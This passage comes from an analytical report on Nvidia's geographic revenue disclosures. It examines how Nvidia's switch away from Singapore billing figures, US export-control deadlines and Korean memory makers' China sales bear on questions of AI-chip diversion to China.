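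Known H20 sales account for only a minority of the fiscal 2026 figure. Subtracting the $4.6 billion from the April quarter and roughly $50 million sold under licences by November 2025 leaves about $15.0 billion. Gaming cards, workstation graphics and chips for cars are obvious candidates for the rest. Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centres was $22.2 billion that year, so Chinese-headquartered customers would have had to account for about two-thirds of it for these products to make up the full $15.0 billion. That is a large share, but it may be more plausible than it looks, because a graphics-card manufacturer with its head office in Hong Kong counts as Chinese even if it sells most of its cards in Europe.

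By the July 2026 quarter, this explanation is no longer enough on its own. Licensed H200s accounted for less than $0.9 billion of the China line, which leaves at least $7.0 billion from other products. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from "Edge Computing", the category that now holds most of what it sells outside data centres, was $7.2 billion. If the other products were all Edge Computing, Chinese-headquartered customers would have had to buy 97% of that category, so they were almost certainly buying data-centre products too.

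Some of those products could be networking equipment or chips below the export-control thresholds. Server makers headquartered in China or Hong Kong could also have been buying accelerators for customers elsewhere. Lenovo, for instance, is headquartered in Hong Kong and sells servers worldwide. Nvidia has not published how much of the line, if any, comes from such purchases, and it did not estimate end customers for China as it did for Taiwan.

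The Taiwan estimate has become less reassuring. Nvidia attributed 86% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers to American and European end customers in the October 2025 quarter, but 76% for the whole of fiscal 2026. If practically all its revenue from Taiwanese customers came from data centres, the average for the other three quarters was about 71%. The remaining 24% for the year was worth up to $10.2 billion, and its end customers could include Chinese companies.

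Nvidia's table for the July 2026 quarter includes no estimate, although the Taiwan line more than doubled in three months, from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion. The customers behind that revenue are unclear, as they were with the Singapore invoices, and the sum is now larger.

### The Singapore subsidiary's $104 billion

On 17 November 2026, the Financial Times reported a third figure, from the statutory accounts that Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary files with the country's company registry. According to the long extract in Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), the subsidiary had revenue of $117.8 billion in the year to January 2026. Of this, $13.6 billion came from another Nvidia company. The other $104 billion came from outside customers, up 72% on the year before.

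The $104 billion in the subsidiary's accounts and the $23.7 billion in Nvidia's last annual figure for Singapore measure different things, so they don't show that Singapore sales more than quadrupled. The Singapore figure, which Nvidia has discontinued, counted sales by any Nvidia company to customers with a billing address in Singapore, while the subsidiary's accounts count only its own sales, wherever the customer is. If the subsidiary sells to a Taiwanese server maker and sends the invoice to Taipei, the sale is in its accounts but would not have been included in the Singapore figure.

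If the subsidiary's external revenue rose by 72% to $104 billion, it was about $61 billion the year before. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore addresses that same year, so at least $37 billion of the subsidiary's sales, or about 60%, went to customers with billing addresses in other countries.

The $104 billion cannot be a measure of sales to Asian companies either, because Nvidia's customers with headquarters outside the United States provided only $66.3 billion of revenue in fiscal 2026. Assuming that the subsidiary and its parent recognise revenue in the same way, at least $38 billion of the subsidiary's external sales were to American companies. The Financial Times noted that the subsidiary served customers from all over the world and that only a small quantity of chips went through Singapore. But it also described the $23.7 billion as revenue that Nvidia's Singapore office had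 generated, although that figure was not based on which office made the sale.

The subsidiary's profit was only $53 million, or about five cents for every $100 of revenue. The Financial Times took this to suggest that Nvidia had little scope to benefit from Singapore's low corporate taxes. Such a thin margin is consistent with a company that mostly passes sales through to the rest of the group, but it doesn't show where the customers sent the chips.

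### Why did Nvidia change the table?

On 20 November 2025, the day after the filing, the pseudonymous writer kakashiii111 criticized the switch in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*, calling it a "truly innovative accounting trick" that had removed a smuggling hotspot from the accounts. A wider argument began a year later, when the Megaspeed investigation became public.

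In November 2026 the journalist Nicole Perlroth wrongly wrote that Nvidia had given no reason for the change. News Made Clear's *Did Singapore disappear from Nvidia's revenue table without explanation?* (2026) checked this against the 10-Q and found the explanation in the footnote. It agreed with Perlroth that the change was a real loss for readers, who could no longer extend the old series.

The more serious accusation is about timing. It comes from the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, in a letter of 2 December 2026 published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). By the senators' account, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, and the Singapore line disappeared from Nvidia's accounts that November. The senators wrote that this "raises questions"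 about whether Nvidia wanted to hide from investors the extent of its ties to Megaspeed. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said there is no evidence of Nvidia chips being smuggled to China.

Wyden and Warren asked Nvidia whether its sales to Megaspeed had contributed to the change, and whether its tax filings had attributed to Singapore revenue that it earned elsewhere, including in China. They also asked for a list of its customers in Singapore with the revenue from each, and for a breakdown by product and country of where the goods billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025 had gone. Full answers to the last two requests would resolve most of the uncertainty about the old Singapore revenue line. Nvidia has until 14 December 2026 to respond.

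Part of the senators' letter misreads Nvidia's old footnote about invoicing in Singapore. The footnote was about goods that mostly never went to Singapore, but the senators took it as a sign that Singapore might be a "transshipment hub" and asked where the chips had gone "after being transshipped through Singapore". Other companies may have transshipped chips through Singapore, but the footnote isn't evidence that they did.

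Huang was asked about the change at a Senate Banking Committee hearing the next day. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, dated it to June 2025, five months too early, and said many senators suspected that most of the smuggling took place in Southeast Asia. IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Scott asked for a complete accounting of Nvidia's revenue from the region and of the chips it had sold or shipped there. Huang agreed to provide one. He said Nvidia had changed its reporting because it was more helpful for shareholders to know "where our chips were being shipped to".

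The new table shows revenue by where customers are headquartered, not by where the chips went. John Reed Stark, a former SEC lawyer, made this objection in EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026), and Nvidia acknowledges in a footnote that the shipping location may differ from the headquarters location. If Nvidia had wanted to tell shareholders where its chips were going, it could have reported revenue by shipping location, which the accounting standards allow. Huang may have been speaking loosely, but his answer does not match the reason Nvidia gave in 2025.

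Shiva Rajgopal, a professor of accounting at Columbia Business School, was more cautious. He said in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026) that correlation is not causation, and that nobody could tell from public information whether concerns about Megaspeed had led to the change. Nvidia did not respond when Rogelberg asked whether the two were connected.

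Nvidia had warned readers about the billing figures since at least 2023, so the flaw it cited was real. But it kept reporting those figures until revenue billed to Singapore had reached 22% of the total and a large customer there was under investigation. It could have published both breakdowns or kept a footnote on Singapore, but it did neither.

On the other hand, a company trying to play down its Chinese business would be unlikely to pick a method that added $7.9 billion to its reported Chinese revenue. But the senators suspect Nvidia of a different aim, hiding a customer in Singapore. The higher Chinese figures were also mostly for earlier periods. In the quarter when Nvidia made the switch, China was down to 5% of revenue.

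The timing would also make sense if Nvidia had nothing to hide. The Singapore revenue line had brought it two years of bad publicity, and it believed the line misled people, so scrutiny could have prompted the change whether or not the suspicion was justified. The revenue tables cannot show why Nvidia made the change, though internal emails or board papers from the autumn of 2025 might.

### The SEC inquiry and the late 10-Q

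The SEC is examining Nvidia's accounting practices, according to two people briefed on the matter whom Reuters cited on 20 November 2026 (Slashdot, *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC*, 2026). The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, and the Wall Street Journal, which had reported it earlier, could not establish its precise focus (Hürriyet Daily News, *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*). It may or may not cover Nvidia's table of revenue by country.

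Nvidia has missed a filing deadline for the first time since 2006. It usually files its 10-Q on the day it announces results, but it announced results for the quarter to October 2026 on 17 November without filing one. On 1 December its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said she still expected to file on time. Three days later Nvidia notified the SEC that it could not.

Nvidia attributed the delay to a material weakness in its internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors before they reach the published accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts* (2026) quoted the notice as saying that senior management had failed to set an appropriate "tone at the top" and had not reported relationships that company policy required them to disclose. These included relationships with a former Megaspeed executive and a former Supermicro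 sales leader.

Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) reported that Nvidia's board has been investigating possible breaches of export-control rules and company policy since 8 November, and that Nvidia is also re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan. Nvidia did not connect these shipments to any particular customer or to China.

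Nvidia withdrew the conclusion in its fiscal 2026 10-K that its controls over financial reporting were effective. It also withdrew its conclusions about disclosure controls in that 10-K and in two later quarterly reports. Nvidia said investors should no longer rely on the opinion of its auditor, PwC, on its controls over financial reporting, as *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) also reported.

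Nvidia did not withdraw the accounts themselves. It said the weaknesses had not caused a misstatement in any published financial statements, though they could cause one in future. The headquarters figures for fiscal 2026 and the first half of fiscal 2027 therefore still stand. But they depend on Nvidia's staff correctly identifying each customer and its head office location, and readers now have less assurance that anyone checked that work properly.

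Nvidia's delayed quarterly report should contain the next figure for China. *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products there that quarter. Nvidia indicated that it would file the report by 9 December. *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described it as delayed on 6 December.

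## How Nvidia's sales moved around export-control deadlines

One quarter's revenue from China is hard to interpret, so analysts also look at how sales change when export rules change. If the US government bans a chip that Chinese companies were buying, Nvidia's revenue from China should fall by about the amount they had been spending on it. If revenue from another country then rises by the same amount, analysts suspect that chips are reaching China through that country. This comparison gives a clear result for April 2025 but a poor one for October 2023. The difference matters because analysts will want to apply the same test to the new restrictions on South-east Asia that took effect in November 2026.

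### The rules and the chips they caught

| Date | US government action | Nvidia accelerators affected |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August and 7 October 2022 | Licence requirement for China, by letter to Nvidia and then by general rule | A100, H100 |
| 17 October 2023 | Tighter thresholds, in force for Nvidia's main data-centre chips from 23 October | A800, H800, L40S |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences worldwide, with compliance from 15 May 2025; abandoned that May | Recent products such as the H200, GB200 and GB300 |
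| 9 April 2025 | Licence requirement for China | H20 |
| August 2025 | First licences for sales to China | H20 |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review of licence applications for China | H200 and weaker chips |
| 19 November 2026 | Licence requirement for five more countries and for data centres serving Chinese companies | Accelerators in classes 3A090 and 4A090 |

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China after the 2022 export rule, but the 2023 rule restricted them too. It then made the H20, which it could sell there until April 2025. BIS also restricted memory chips in December 2024, which affected the Korean manufacturers more than Nvidia.

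Unlike the other controls, the AI Diffusion Rule never came into use. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, it took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, so buyers in much of the world had reason to expect a licence requirement for about four months. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026.

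The H200 decision loosened the rules only for sales into China itself. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth on their merits instead of presuming refusal. A seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it has shipped for use in the United States. The presumption of refusal still applies to Chinese companies' operations in other countries, such as a Beijing company's data centre in Malaysia.

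### Comparing the quarters

Buyers who expect a restriction may order early, which is known as pull-forward. This should produce an unusual rise in revenue before the deadline and a drop after it. The simplest comparison is between the change in one country's revenue and the change in Nvidia's total, from the last quarter before a rule to the first quarter after it. If the rule stops sales altogether, however, revenue drops whether or not anyone bought early, so only the rise can indicate pull-forward.

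Revenue also leaves out orders that Nvidia expected to fill and couldn't. Four other items in its accounts may contain traces of them:

- Inventory grows if chips made for a lost customer stay in the warehouse.
- Purchase commitments are sums that Nvidia has promised to suppliers for future production. It would try to reduce them if it expected to sell less.
- Provisions are charges against profit for stock that Nvidia doubts it can sell, and for components that it must pay for but may not need.
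- Customer deposits are payments in advance. They may rise when buyers are in a hurry, and fall when Nvidia delivers the goods or returns the money.

Nvidia doesn't split any of these figures by the customer's country. They are useful mainly when the company ties an amount to a particular product, as it did with the H20.

The published dates of the export rules can also mislead, because the restrictions reached Nvidia earlier. The October 2023 rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that it applied immediately to its main data-centre chips. Nvidia's quarter ended six days later. Chinese buyers lost several weeks of deliveries they had planned on, so fewer sales were pulled forward than the published deadline would suggest. In 2022 the government's letter to Nvidia came six weeks before the general rule of 7 October, so dating the restriction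 to 7 October wrongly counts those six weeks as unrestricted.

The 2022 figures also show that sales can change for reasons unrelated to export controls. Revenue billed to China fell by 28% in the quarter when Nvidia first needed licences for the A100 and H100. It had already fallen by 23% the quarter before, with no new rule, because gaming-card sales were collapsing. Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue fell from $3.6 billion to $1.6 billion over those two quarters. Kress also said at the time that sales of alternative products in China had largely made up for the restricted ones.

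Limited supply is harder to account for. When Nvidia cannot make enough accelerators, losing its Chinese buyers may not reduce its sales, because other customers take the chips. New products can also hide a loss of Chinese buyers by raising sales everywhere. If customers postpone orders until the next generation arrives, the resulting drop in sales can be mistaken for such a loss.

For the diffusion rule, the comparison can't distinguish between the explanations. Revenue billed to Singapore rose from $6.3 billion to $9.0 billion in the quarter to 27 April 2025, which could reflect buyers hurrying to beat the May deadline. But Chinese companies probably also had a lot of lawful H20 purchases billed there that quarter. Singapore revenue rose again in the following quarter, which doesn't help settle the question because the deadline had gone by then and buyers had no reason to cut back. The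 server makers' sales before May 2025 are a better place to look for a rush.

### October 2023: did Singapore replace China?

In November 2023, Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, said that sales to China and other affected destinations of products that needed a licence under the October 2023 rule had made up 20–25% of data-centre revenue over the past few quarters. In February 2024 she put China at a mid-single-digit percentage of data-centre revenue for the quarter to January.

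Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $14.5 billion in the October quarter and $18.4 billion in the January quarter. If "mid-single-digit" means 4–6%, sales fell from roughly $2.9–3.6 billion to $0.7–1.1 billion. The first range slightly overstates sales to China because it includes the other destinations. Revenue billed to China, which also includes gaming cards, fell by $2.1 billion. The two sources agree reasonably well and clearly show that the rule cut Nvidia's direct sales.

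Some suspected that these sales had moved to Singapore. The table compares revenue by billing location in the quarter that ended in October 2023 with revenue in the next three quarters. The last row subtracts the growth Singapore would have had if its revenue had grown at the same rate as Nvidia's total.

| Change since the October 2023 quarter, $ million | January 2024 | April 2024 | July 2024 |
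|---|---|---|---|
| China (incl. Hong Kong) | −2,084 | −1,539 | −363 |
| Singapore | −377 | +1,335 | +2,920 |
| Singapore, beyond Nvidia's overall growth | −971 | +153 | +1,143 |

Most of the rise in Nvidia's Singapore revenue in the April 2024 quarter was in line with the company's overall growth, although it looks like a swap with China. Singapore was up $1.3 billion and China was down $1.5 billion, but Nvidia's total revenue had grown by 44% over the same period, and Singapore's by 49%. Only $153 million of Singapore's rise exceeded the overall growth rate, a tenth of China's decline.

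The other two quarters fit even less well with the idea that sales through Singapore replaced direct sales to China. One would expect replacement sales to be highest while direct sales were closed off. Singapore revenue instead fell in the January quarter, just when the Chinese sales disappeared. By July it had grown much faster than the rest of Nvidia's revenue, but by then Nvidia was selling H20s in China and its revenue there had almost recovered.

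Chinese companies may still have contributed to the growth in Singapore. Recast figures in Nvidia's 10-Q for October 2025 show revenue of $17,230 million from customers headquartered in China in the first nine months of fiscal 2025, including $8,142 million in the last three, which leaves $9,088 million for the half-year to July 2024. Nvidia billed only $6,158 million to China in that half-year, so it billed a net $2.9 billion of Chinese companies' purchases to addresses elsewhere.

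If Nvidia billed all of that $2.9 billion to Singapore, it made up 30% of Singapore revenue for the half-year. It could also account for 63% of the increase over the previous half-year, or less if Chinese companies already had purchases billed there. These are generous assumptions, but Chinese buyers may well have contributed to the rise. Their purchases could have been lawful H20s or gaming cards. There is no sign in the figures that the lost A800 and H800 sales resumed through another billing location.

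The ban could have raised Singapore revenue without any Chinese buyer being involved, even if the increase had exactly matched the fall in China revenue. Accelerators were scarce in late 2023, and Kress expected growth in other regions to more than offset the decline in China. Chips that Nvidia could no longer sell to Chinese customers went to others who were waiting, some of whom presumably received their invoices in Singapore.

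### April 2025: counting the H20s that Nvidia didn't sell

The H20 is a much better test, because Nvidia disclosed how much it lost in sales. Nvidia (2025) reported that in the quarter to 27 April 2025 it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before 9 April and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It forecast revenue of $45.0 billion for the following quarter, and said this would have been about $8.0 billion higher without the restriction.

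Adding the missing H20s to the revenue from customers with Chinese headquarters gives a rough measure of demand:

| $ billion | Quarter to April 2025 | Quarter to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers with headquarters in China | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| H20 sales that Nvidia said it had lost | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Estimated demand | 12.2 | 12.0 |

Revenue fell by 59% even though demand hardly changed. Someone who saw only the revenue table might have concluded that Chinese companies had bought enough chips early to last a while.

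The estimate assumes that companies headquartered in China would have bought all the missing H20s, which seems likely because Nvidia designed the chip primarily for that market. The $8.0 billion figure is less reliable because it is a forecast of sales that never happened, and Nvidia opposed the restriction, so it had an interest in making the cost look large. But investors would have noticed if Nvidia's overall revenue forecast had been far off, and actual revenue was $46.7 billion, fairly close to the forecast $45.0 billion.

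Buyers may have rushed to order H20s because they expected a ban, but Nvidia's sales also fit other explanations. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the first 72 days of the quarter, or about $64 million a day. The $2.5 billion that it couldn't ship would have gone out over the remaining 19 days, at about $132 million a day, so orders were evidently running well ahead of earlier deliveries. The pattern would look the same if Nvidia had scheduled more deliveries for the end of the quarter. Companies adopting DeepSeek's new models also had a reason to want more H20s that spring. And a short rush should have reduced demand in the next quarter, whereas Nvidia expected demand to increase.

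The $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase obligations is a partial check on the $10.5 billion of lost sales. The charge measures cost, so converting it to revenue requires a guess at the chip's profit margin. Nvidia's costs that quarter, excluding the charge, were 28.7% of its revenue. If the same ratio held for the H20, the stock and components would have been enough for about $15.8 billion of sales. If the H20 cost half its price to make, they would have been enough for $9.1 billion. The $10.5 billion figure falls between these two estimates.

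In its results for July 2026, Nvidia (2026) noted that it had released $180 million of the H20 provision in the July 2025 quarter, when it sold $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. If the release equals what those chips had cost, the cost was 28% of the price, and the margin was close to the company average. The whole charge would then correspond to about $16 billion of sales, or about two quarters' worth at the expected rate. This estimate is rough because some of the charge was for components that Nvidia had ordered and might never have turned into chips. The charge also excludes whatever Nvidia could reuse in other products, which is partly why it was lower than the maximum of $5.5 billion that Nvidia had warned of in April.

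Nvidia's inventory rose from $10.1 billion to $11.3 billion during the April quarter, even though the company was writing off H20s, because it was building up production of its new Blackwell generation. The inventory total alone would therefore not have shown the write-off. The charge was much easier to see in the gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, which fell from 73.0% to 60.5%. Without the charge, it would have been 71.3%.

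The H20 worked so well as a test because nearly all its buyers were in China, and a ban left Nvidia with stock that few others wanted. In less than four months, Chinese buyers missed out on about $10.5 billion of chips that they had ordered or that Nvidia expected them to order. This unmet demand suggests there was an incentive for diversion. Buyers could have turned to Chinese-made chips, rented computing power abroad, bought smuggled accelerators or gone without, but Nvidia's accounts don't show how much of the demand went to each.

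### Licences that produced few sales

Nvidia recovered little of the revenue after the US government granted some licences for the H20 in August 2025. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the proceeds. By the time of its 10-Q that November, Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20s under the licences.

In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and purchase obligations. It had US permission to sell the chips, but the Chinese government had restricted purchases. The licensed shipments came only after the charge. A reader who knew only the US rules would have expected sales to rise after January 2026. Because the charge looks like a smaller version of the H20 one in the accounts, that reader might have thought Washington had tightened the rules again.

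Nvidia's forecasts did not include those shipments. In August 2026 it predicted revenue of $108.0 billion for the October quarter, assuming no data-centre compute revenue from China. It reported $115.8 billion, beating the forecast by $7.8 billion. The licensed chips brought in $2.4 billion, just under a third of that difference.

secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's November forecast of $130.0 billion for the quarter to January 2027 again assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China. That assumption may prove accurate this time, because Nvidia has stopped the licensed shipments. But the forecast covers only Nvidia's own sales to China, not chips that reach the country through other companies.

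### The halt in South-east Asia

The November 2026 rule targets those indirect routes. BIS now requires licences for five countries, which it considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion to China. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had gone further in all of them except Brazil. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' summary of the report, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Partners such as Dell and Supermicro then told their customers about the halt. The Financial Times cited three people familiar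 with the matter. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary while the companies worked out how to comply. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately comment.

Nvidia's revenue table is a bad place to look for the drop in sales one might expect if these countries had been an important route to China. Customers headquartered in any of the four countries fall under "Other", which came to only $1.3 billion in the July 2026 quarter, or 1.3% of revenue, so losing them all would have little effect on the total. Most of the affected sales probably go through server makers, and Nvidia therefore counts them under the United States or Taiwan, among tens of billions of dollars of other orders.

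Total revenue may not fall either. Nvidia said in its July 2026 10-Q that it faced supply constraints, so it could probably sell servers that can't go to Malaysia elsewhere, such as in Texas. A repeat of the H20 charge is unlikely for the same reason, since Nvidia has little reason to write off a Blackwell server that many other customers could buy. Its purchase commitments have also been growing too fast for a regional loss to be visible in them. They rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Inventory was growing too, and the July figure of $31.6 billion was almost 50% higher than in January.

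The forecast growth for the January quarter also looks larger because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Revenue of $130.0 billion would be 12% more than in the October quarter, but only 4% more per week. The January quarter also began 24 days before the rule took effect.

A drop in deliveries to the four countries that lasts after BIS has started to grant licences would therefore suggest a route to China. Customers with ordinary projects can apply and wait, but a reseller that had been sending servers on to China would have trouble explaining its end users to BIS, so its orders should stop permanently. A subsequent jump in sales in a nearby country outside the new rule, without an obvious boom in local data centres, would be further evidence. Nvidia doesn't publish shipments by country, so evidence of any such pattern would have to come from the accounts of server makers and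 distributors or from trade statistics.

A lasting drop could still have other causes:

- Data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies may lose those tenants and stop expanding. This would be evidence of offshore use, not of diversion.
- Nvidia might turn away legitimate customers in the region because it is under investigation over Megaspeed and wants to avoid further risk.
- BIS might process applications slowly, or refuse them for reasons that have nothing to do with the particular customer.
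- Operators might be short of electricity or financing, or wait for Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, which has only just begun to ship.

The absence of a drop would also be ambiguous. The rule exempts buyers with a US parent company, so American cloud companies could take over some of the capacity. Chinese customers might even rent from them, up to the limit the new rule sets for each data centre.

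A clean comparison will have to wait for the quarter that begins in May 2027, the first to fall entirely after the rule's deadlines. The rule's 30-day exception for certain shipments already on their way runs to mid-December 2026. Its 90-day period for existing data centres ends on 17 February 2027, when Nvidia will already be in its next quarter.

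## What Samsung's and SK Hynix's accounts show

Almost every accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mounted in stacks next to the processor. Only Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in large quantities. Their sales to China can also provide signs of AI chips there, although mostly of chips that China designs itself.

### Why memory is evidence

Each accelerator design has room for a fixed number of HBM stacks. Nvidia's H100 has six positions and its 80-gigabyte version uses five of them, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Blackwell has eight stacks, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Anyone who knows how many stacks a chip designer received can therefore work out the most accelerators it could have built.

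Samsung's and SK Hynix's accounts don't help much in tracing smuggled Nvidia chips. The memory for an H100 goes to the plant that assembles the accelerator, usually in Taiwan. If a reseller later diverts the finished chip to China, the memory maker has already recorded its sale to a different buyer.

For Chinese designs such as Huawei's Ascend series, memory is more revealing, because China has made very little HBM. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, called HBM the bottleneck in Ascend production. It forecast that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce only about two million HBM stacks in 2026.

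There is physical evidence that Huawei used Korean memory. An account on SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, describes chip samples containing HBM2E, an older generation of memory, from both Samsung and SK Hynix. Both companies said they stopped doing business with Huawei when the US restrictions on it began, but Huawei could still have bought their memory through other firms.

### How the two companies sort their sales

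Samsung Electronics (2024) divides its revenue into Korea, America, Europe, China, and "Asia and Africa", and doesn't list Taiwan separately. Samsung doesn't specify in its regional note whether it sorts sales by billing, headquarters or shipping location, although IFRS 8 requires this disclosure. It also reports worldwide memory revenue, but doesn't split it by region or separate HBM from other memory.

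Samsung also publishes two figures for China revenue. Its consolidated accounts, which cover the whole group, show 23.5 trillion won for the first half of 2024. Samsung Electronics' *2024 Half Interim Report* (2024) also gives a figure for the parent company alone, 32.3 trillion won. That figure includes the parent's sales to its own subsidiaries, one of which sells semiconductors from Shanghai. The consolidated figure excludes sales within the group.

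The press mostly quoted the larger figure for Samsung's China revenue. The South China Morning Post reported that it had risen 82% to 32.35 trillion won, or 31% of the company's regional total. In the consolidated accounts, China revenue rose 98% but made up only 16% of the total. The consolidated figures are more useful here because they count sales to outside customers.

The South China Morning Post describes SK Hynix's China figure as revenue from clients in the country. That description does not specify how a client's location is determined.

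The same uncertainty affects SK Hynix's US sales. Hwang reported in *SK Hynix's turnaround gains traction from US, China*, an article for the Korean business site KED Global, that revenue at the company's US sales arm nearly tripled to 12.19 trillion won in the first half of 2024. That is equal to 42% of SK Hynix's total revenue. Memory sold to Nvidia would count as American by headquarters location. But the HBM stacks have to go to the plant where TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, mounts them beside the processor, so much of the same memory could count as Taiwanese by shipping location.

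### Sales to China since 2023

The table below gives Samsung's consolidated figures in trillion won. The full-year figures come from Samsung's 2025 annual accounts, and the latest figures come from its half-year accounts (Samsung Electronics, 2026).

| Period | China revenue | China's share of total revenue | Memory revenue, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 11.9 | 10% | 17.9 |
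| First half of 2024 | 23.5 | 16% | 39.2 |
| Full year 2024 | 43.9 | 15% | 84.5 |
| First half of 2025 | 19.2 | 12% | 40.2 |
| Full year 2025 | 47.3 | 14% | 104.1 |
| First half of 2026 | 71.4 | 23% | 195.6 |

SK Hynix's China sales more than doubled, from 3.88 trillion won in the first half of 2023 to 8.61 trillion won in the first half of 2024, Evertiq reported.

The largest change came in 2026, when Samsung sold about 50% more to China in six months than in all of 2025. Its China sales in the June quarter were 43.3 trillion won (about $30 billion), nearly four times the China revenue that Nvidia reported for the three months to July.

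Higher prices for ordinary memory would raise Samsung's revenue from China even if no HBM went there, so the increase should not be read as a surge in HBM sales. Fortune (2026) attributed Samsung's results to rising chip prices as well as larger HBM shipments. By then, sales of HBM to China had required a US licence for about 18 months. Samsung's China revenue was 4.2 times as high as in the June quarter of 2025, while its worldwide memory revenue was 5.7 times as high.

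Phone demand also affects Samsung's China revenue, because Samsung supplies components to phone makers. StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Electronics* (2026) reported that weak phone demand in China hurt the Samsung business that designs phone processors and image sensors, in the same quarter that total China revenue jumped. The regional table shows only the net result.

### The stockpiling of 2024

The Reuters article *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reported in August 2024, citing three unnamed sources, that Huawei, Baidu and some Chinese start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM. The companies had been buying more since the start of the year. In the version published in Qatar Tribune, one source said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half. Most of the buyers wanted HBM2E, which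 was two generations behind the best memory then available, according to Asia Times' *China racing to stockpile AI-powering HBM chips*.

The buyers had good reason to expect a ban, because newspapers were reporting by the end of July that the US government was considering one. OECD's *US Considers Restrictions on AI Memory Chips Exports to China* (2024) collects these articles.

Samsung's China revenue doubled in exactly this half-year, which looks like confirmation. But its memory revenue worldwide grew even faster, by 119%. The industry was coming out of a slump, and Samsung's average memory price was about 60% higher than a year earlier. If Chinese customers had bought the same goods as in 2023 and paid 60% more for all of them, the China line would already have reached 19 trillion won. That overstates the effect of memory prices, because the line also contains other products. (Some of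 the price rise could also come from HBM itself, which costs more than ordinary memory and so pulls up the average.)

SemiAnalysis's own estimates suggest that HBM played a small part in the increase. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks of HBM directly to China, of which 7 million shipped in December 2024, leaving 4.4 million for all other periods. Even if Samsung sold all 4.4 million in the first half of 2024, they would explain the whole increase of 11.6 trillion won (about $8.7 billion) only at a price of almost $2,000 a stack. The eight stacks in an Ascend 910C would then cost about $16,000, which is implausible for such an old generation of HBM. At an assumed price of $200 a stack, the 4.4 million stacks would account for a tenth of the increase.

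SK Hynix's figures support the same conclusion. Its total revenue rose from 12.3 trillion won to 28.8 trillion, according to Daum's *SK hynix sales more than double in China, US in H1* (2024), so China's share of revenue fell from 32% to 30%. About a third of the company's revenue growth came from NAND flash, the memory used for storage, which is unrelated to HBM.

None of this contradicts the Reuters report. Chinese companies could have bought a large number of HBM stacks relative to their needs, and even accounted for 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue, without making much difference to a sales figure that also includes ordinary memory, phone parts and display panels.

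### The December 2024 rule

According to Patel and colleagues, BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. They describe the rule as covering anything "more advanced than HBM2E". But SemiAnalysis's account of how HBM2E kept reaching China after the deadline only makes sense if HBM2E needed a licence too.

The deadline fell on the last day of Samsung's fourth quarter, so any sales pulled forward to beat it should show up in that quarter, and the drop in the next. Patel and colleagues say Samsung rushed 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline.

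Samsung's revenue changed as follows, in trillion won. The September 2024 figures come from the third-quarter accounts of Samsung Electronics (2024), and those for December and March were calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter ending | China | Asia and Africa | Memory revenue, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 21.7 |
| September 2024 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 22.3 |
| December 2024 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 23.0 |
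| March 2025 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 19.1 |
| June 2025 | 10.2 | 12.4 | 21.2 |

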